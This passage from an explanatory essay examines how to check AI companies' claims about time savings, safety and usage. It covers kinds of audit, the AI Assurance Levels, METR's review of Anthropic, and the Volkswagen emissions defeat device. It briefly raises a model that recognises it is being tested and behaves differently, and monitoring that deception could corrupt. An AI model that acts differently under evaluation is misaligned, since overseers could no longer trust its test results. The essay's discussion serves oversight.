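An average can also hide large differences between people. Seven hours could mean that everyone saves seven, or that one scientist in five saves 23 and the rest save three. Savings among US workers in general are very uneven. For *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 adults that summer and found that 33% of workers used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. The 9% of workers who reported saving eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved.

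METR's first trial doesn't show that the scientists are mistaken, because they do different work with tools that are over a year newer. Many of them may really save seven hours or more. But like the developers in that trial, they have to estimate how long their work would have taken without AI, which is difficult. Google sells AI tools and employs many of the study's researchers, but they gave prominence to less flattering results, including that 41% of the scientists had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. A scientist who saves time on analysis but has to wait months for an experiment may not make discoveries any sooner.

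A trial of a new tool could avoid METR's problem with refusals because nobody would have to give up the AI they already have. The company releasing the tool could give a random half of interested laboratories access six months before the rest. Researchers could then compare working hours, completed experiments and errors in the two groups. This would measure only what the new tool adds to the AI already in use.

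### Does popularity show that a product is safe?

People sometimes argue that a product must be safe because so many people use it. The argument needs four premises:

1. Many people keep using the product.
2. They would notice if it did harm.
3. They would stop using it if they noticed harm.
4. Any harm would fall on the users themselves.

A user count alone doesn't establish the first premise, because new users can replace those who leave. If 10 million people join a service each month and 8 million quit, it grows by 2 million users a month even though it disappoints most of the people who try it.

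The second premise is reasonable for faults that are frequent and obvious. Robotaxi riders notice harsh braking, strange routes and being dropped off on the wrong street, but they can't notice a difference in the rate of serious crashes. Waymo claims on its home page, which uses older data than its hub, that it has had 35 fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. If Waymo had been no safer than human drivers, and each of the 35 extra crashes had led to a one-star rating, its satisfaction rate after 20 million rides would still have been 93%.

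One person's experience reveals very little about rare harm. By the rule of three, someone who has taken 100 rides without an injury can rule out only injury rates above about 3 per 100 rides, and a rate just below that would still be very dangerous. Delayed harm is also hard to notice. A person who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice may fall ill months later and never connect the illness to the advice.

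The third premise fails when people can't easily stop using a product, such as when their employer requires it. People also keep using things they know are dangerous if they think the benefits are worth it. Hundreds of millions of people smoke, and many of them have read the health warnings. Continued use suggests that people find a product worthwhile, but not necessarily that they think it's safe.

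The fourth premise is false for many AI systems. A Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman who was not its passenger along a San Francisco street. A teacher may be delighted with an AI detector that wrongly flags students' work, but the students don't get to rate it. Only 22% of the adults in Batur and Pendyala's survey said they would feel comfortable walking or cycling near a self-driving car, but Waymo's satisfaction rate covers only riders.

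Repeat use is fair evidence when any harm would be common, quick, easy to trace to the product and borne by users who are free to switch. A dictation app comes close to meeting these conditions. If it often got words wrong, users would see the mistakes and could try a rival the same day, so people who stay for a year are probably getting acceptable transcripts. Their continued use still wouldn't show whether the app keeps their recordings private, because they can't see that.

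Heavy use also makes it possible to measure rare harms, because it produces enough cases to count, provided someone records them. Waymo's millions of rides are useful evidence about serious crashes because those crashes leave reports that outsiders can examine. A chatbot with a billion users might cause a rare kind of harm thousands of times a year without anyone noticing a pattern, if each case looked like one person's bad luck.

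## What independent verification requires

Users can't see rare harms for themselves, so they depend on somebody who can inspect the records. How independent that person is depends on four things:

- **Control:** whether the company can direct the work, or end it when the findings are bad.
- **Payment:** whether the checker's income depends on the result, or on pleasing the company enough to be hired again.
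- **Access:** whether the checker sees enough to find out that a claim is false.
- **Freedom to publish:** whether the checker can report an unwelcome finding and tell readers what the company held back.

Few real checks do well on all four requirements. Noah Goodall could publish his work on Autopilot without anyone's permission, but he had to use another study's figures for the mix of roads because Tesla had kept its own private. Tesla's engineers have those figures but aren't independent, because they work for the company.

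Peer review, which Waymo cites in support of its papers, also meets only some of the conditions. The journal chooses the reviewers, and the company doesn't pay them. But reviewers usually see a manuscript rather than vehicle logs, their comments often stay confidential, and a company can take a rejected paper to another journal. Reviewers also see only the studies the company chose to submit.

### Six forms of checking

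| Form of checking | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a published method | Mismatched definitions, such as airbag crashes compared with tow-away crashes | Anything wrong with the data |
| Recalculating from public data | Wrong arithmetic, or a flattering choice of benchmark or period | Incidents missing from the data |
| Matching against records the company doesn't keep | Missing incidents | Incidents that no outsider recorded |
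| Inspecting raw data under a confidentiality agreement | Misdescribed incidents, unpublished bad results | Problems outside the sample, or after the visit |
| Continuous audit | Later changes to the product or the counting rule | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring |
| Randomized or staged rollout | Selection effects and confounders that no record shows | Harms too rare or too slow for the trial |

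Weaker forms of verification can still be very useful. A researcher read the method behind Tesla's "ten times safer" claim, redid the comparison with public data, and got about three times safer instead.

Matching can also show roughly how many incidents are missing from both lists. If appearing on one list doesn't affect an incident's chance of appearing on the other, then

estimated total = company's count × outsiders' count / number on both lists

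Suppose a robotaxi company lists 180 crashes, police and insurers list 50, and 45 of those 50 are also on the company's list. The company has recorded 90% of the crashes that outsiders know about. If it has recorded the same share of all crashes, the estimated total is 180 / 0.9 = 200, and the company is missing about 20, of which outsiders have found five. In practice, severe crashes are more likely to reach both lists, which makes the estimate too low.

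Someone inspecting raw data has to check both that the company described its listed crashes accurately and that it listed every crash. If an inspector draws 300 crash files at random, compares each with the car's video and finds no false descriptions, the inspector can conclude with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that less than 1% of the descriptions are false. This sample cannot reveal crashes the company never listed. To find those, the inspector has to search the vehicle logs for sudden stops and impacts, and check that each real crash is on the list.

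An inspector can also find figures that a company keeps but doesn't publish. Former Tesla employees told Reuters that screens in the company's Utah office displayed how many miles FSD drove between driver interventions. One of them said the figure went "up and down like the stock market", with no consistent improvement. Reuters relied on what they remembered, but an inspector could ask for the whole series and compare it with Tesla's public statements.

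A randomized rollout tests whether the product caused an improvement, whereas the other five test whether the records are accurate. It can be inexpensive, because developers often release a new version to some users before others and could choose those users at random. If only the company counts the results, someone else still has to check them.

### The AI Assurance Levels

The most detailed plan for checking the leading AI developers is the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, once led policy research at OpenAI. That month he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). AVERI plans some pilot audits, but Brundage describes it in *The Launch of AVERI* as closer to a think tank than to an auditor.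 According to The Decoder, it had raised $7.5 million by its launch, including donations from employees of leading AI companies. This tie to the companies is worth disclosing, although Brundage takes the donations as a sign that insiders want more accountability.

The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust |
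|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on and off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the internals of key systems, samples of training and test logs, incident records, interviews with staff | That the unsampled areas resemble the sampled ones, and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone |
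| AAL-3, high | Years | Everything, including model weights, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | Very little, since the audit assumes a company may be trying to cheat |

Suppose the invented chatbot firm, whose harmful replies fell by 80% on 1,000 prompts, hired an auditor. At AAL-1, the auditor could test both models with its own prompts to see whether the improvement held. At AAL-2, it could also rerun the firm's test and look for signs that the firm had tried five sets of prompts and published only the best result. If the firm had carefully hidden the other four results, finding them would probably require the continuous access of AAL-3. Detecting forged logs could require AAL-4.

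Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, who could be defined as companies that, at some point in the past year, had a system within three months of the best at the time. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. AAL-3 and AAL-4 still need technical research, and AAL-4 borrows from arms control, where each side assumes that the other might cheat.

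An accurate audit can also give a misleading picture of the company if it covers too little or goes out of date. The auditor may study the public chatbot while a riskier model runs inside the company, or the company may relax a filter soon after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to cover the whole organization and certificates to lapse when the conditions behind them change. At AAL-2, auditors would also confirm that the model they tested is the one customers are using.

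The proposal covers only some of the figures that companies report. Its risk categories include emotional dependence on chatbots and psychosis linked to them, so an auditor could examine OpenAI's distress estimates. It doesn't cover driverless cars, user counts or revenue.

### What AI companies have accepted since

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. One of its four layers of control is an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether a company's safeguards work. The accord is voluntary. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

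In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by January 31, 2027, The Jerusalem Post reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. There is also no listed deadline for publishing their findings.

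Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also doesn't define who counts as an auditor or what independence requires. A firm that helped design a company's safeguards could be hired to judge them, or could agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right that these definitions are missing.

Anthropic has publicly gone furthest toward independent verification. In October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR access like an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

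METR published two documents three weeks later. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but it said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. People who read only Anthropic's report would not have learned that an informed outsider disagreed about the threshold.

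The companion document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. So readers know METR's conclusions and roughly how much evidence supports them, but they can't check the reasoning. METR's access resembles AAL-2, though its work may not have lasted the months that level calls for.

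Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke its authority, and that its people are too close to Anthropic's. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. Financial auditors face much stricter rules. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, also reports political attacks on some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long been concerned with risks from AI.

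Gyges is right that METR can't compel Anthropic to do anything, and a company that can end an arrangement has some control over it. But METR's published disagreement is evidence that the arrangement has substance. Anthropic also couldn't end it now without people noticing, which gives METR some protection that a confidential contractor lacks.

Anthropic has also hired Accenture, a consulting firm, to conduct evaluations inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it would need to keep that work well apart from its evaluations. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

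Google's position was weaker before the accord. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommended that Google DeepMind establish an independent audit and found it unclear which internal body could stop a release without executives' agreement.

### How outsiders caught Volkswagen

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two were Volkswagens, which emitted up to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Both models had passed the official laboratory test.

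Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. Regulators kept testing and refused to approve its next model year's cars, and the company admitted the truth in September 2015. Its software recognized the laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned on the full emissions controls only during the test.

The researchers succeeded without seeing the software because they measured the cars in real use, where the trick didn't work. AI developers face a related problem when a model recognizes a test, even if nobody intended it to. A laboratory score alone can't rule this out, so an outside evaluator also needs some evidence from ordinary use. The case also shows why an evaluator needs a powerful ally. The university published its results more than a year before Volkswagen confessed, and the threat to future sales was what led the company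 to do so.

The EU has since written independence rules into law for large online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result. A firm can't do the audit if it sold the platform related consulting in the previous 12 months, and it can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform has to give the auditor access to its data and premises, and to publish the report, though it may remove confidential information. These rules settle most of the questions the White House accord leaves open, but the platform still chooses its auditor.

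### Who can punish a misleading figure

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires an advertiser to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. "A smarter way to travel" is an opinion and needs no evidence, but "seven times fewer major collisions" is an objective claim. An advertiser that cites a particular kind of proof, such as a test, must have at least that proof. Otherwise, the evidence required depends on factors such as how much harm a false claim could do and what experts in the field would consider adequate. A literally true statement can still break the law if it leaves consumers with a false impression.

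Tesla's crash statistics seem to fall under these rules. Ten traffic-safety researchers told Reuters that the company's comparisons amounted to misleading marketing. For a May 2026 investigation, Reuters asked NHTSA about Tesla's claims. NHTSA referred the questions to the FTC, which declined to comment and had brought no enforcement action against Tesla. Senators Markey and Blumenthal then sent their questions to NHTSA. Responsibility is unclear enough that each agency can leave the matter to the other.

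The FTC does act against smaller companies, as its order against Workado shows, but it generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, only for breaking the order that follows. Consumers can't sue under the FTC's statute, but many states let them sue under state consumer-protection laws, and state attorneys general can bring cases, as Texas did against Pieces Technologies. Competitors can sue over false advertising under the federal Lanham Act. A rival carmaker, for example, could use it to challenge an unfair comparison, and would have the money and expertise to do so.

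State regulators can also act against deceptive marketing. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that Tesla had marketed Autopilot deceptively, and Tesla later stopped using the name in its marketing there. That case was about the name, so it didn't test Tesla's crash statistics.

Securities law protects investors rather than customers. The main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, bans false statements and misleading half-truths that would matter to someone buying or selling shares. It applies to private companies too. In 2025, federal prosecutors and the SEC charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with telling investors that AI handled nearly all its purchases. Prosecutors alleged that the true rate was effectively zero and that contractors did the work by hand.

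A company can often avoid liability by staying silent. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that a pure omission doesn't violate the part of SEC Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, although a half-truth does. So a company doesn't have to publish a weekly user count, but it takes a legal risk if it publishes one that would mislead investors without an explanation of how users are counted. SEC guidance from 2020 asks public companies to define such metrics, explain how they calculate them and disclose changes of method. Investors suing under Rule 10b-5 must also prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly, which they don't have to prove when suing over a material misstatement in a prospectus.

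None of these laws makes a company prove its figures to an outsider before publishing them. Someone with the right to sue can enforce the laws afterward, but only if that person notices a problem and can get the evidence.

### Objections to outside checking

Companies object that auditors could leak trade secrets, but many figures, such as a robotaxi company's mileage or a chatbot's rule for counting users, would hardly help a rival build a better product. For more sensitive information, such as model weights and training methods, Brundage and colleagues suggest following the practice used in mergers, where a few outsiders under strict agreements read sensitive files in a sealed environment. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss ways of producing trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). One option is to run an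 auditor's software on data that the auditor never sees. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested a system of this kind, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

User privacy is a more serious concern, because the people in the conversations haven't agreed to an audit. Companies and auditors can reduce this risk by keeping the sample small, removing names, and having auditors read the conversations on the company's systems and take away only totals. Strangers would still read some users' conversations. But companies already let staff and contractors read some conversations to improve their models, and it would be odd to allow that and refuse a check on safety.

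Cost is a weak reason for the largest developers to object to independent audits. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million a year for the higher levels. At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A startup with ten employees couldn't afford these audits, but it could publish its method and test data at almost no cost.

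The hardest problem is that the audited company usually pays the auditor. Even with a fixed fee, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested an alternative with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the regulator instead assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The study can't completely separate the effects of payment, assignment and checking.

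AI companies could pay into a similar fund, and a regulator or insurer could choose the auditors. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress toward alternatives by the end of 2026. Anthropic wrote in September that there was no settled system for funding evaluators.

Few people are qualified to audit frontier AI, and many of them own shares in the companies that build it. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let recent employees help with narrow technical tasks if they disclosed their ties. The usual accounting safeguards are also awkward to apply in such a small market. Other fields often treat an auditor as too dependent if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor with only frontier AI clients would need at least seven paying equal fees to keep each below 15%, but only six companies signed the accord.

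More money and training will help, but evaluation methods also have to improve. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that systems are changing faster than the ways of evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues also want a body that inspects the auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the US. The shortage of AI auditors matters less for ordinary figures, because an accountant can check a count of paying users and a statistician with no knowledge of neural networks can check a crash rate.

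### The least evidence to ask for

The evidence in this table is a minimum. A claim that could cost lives if it is wrong deserves more.

| Claim | Least evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| A driverless fleet crashes less than human drivers | Miles, a crash list that outsiders can match to official reports, a benchmark for the same streets, and one recount by outsiders |
| Driver assistance prevents crashes | Crash counts and miles with the system on and off, for similar cars, drivers and conditions; a randomized trial if the company claims a precise effect |
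| No serious incidents so far | The definition of "serious", the amount of use, and the upper bound from the rule of three |
| Few chatbot users are in distress | Definitions, the detector's error rates as measured by independent clinicians, and a corrected range |
| A new model is safer than the last | Both models' results on the same prompts, the grading rule, and a test that an outsider designed |
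| A product is 98% accurate | A test on the buyer's own data, with missed cases and false alarms reported separately |
| A frontier model poses little catastrophic risk | An AAL-1 audit, or AAL-2 for the most advanced developers, with a statement of what the company redacted |
| A billion people use a product each week | A written counting rule, the same rule in every period, and an outside indicator that roughly agrees |
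| Revenue is growing fast | Audited accounts, or the formula behind a run rate until they appear |
| Customers trust or like a product | The question, the response rate, and answers from people who stopped using it |
| A tool saves time | Measured time from a randomized or staged comparison, including time spent checking and correcting |
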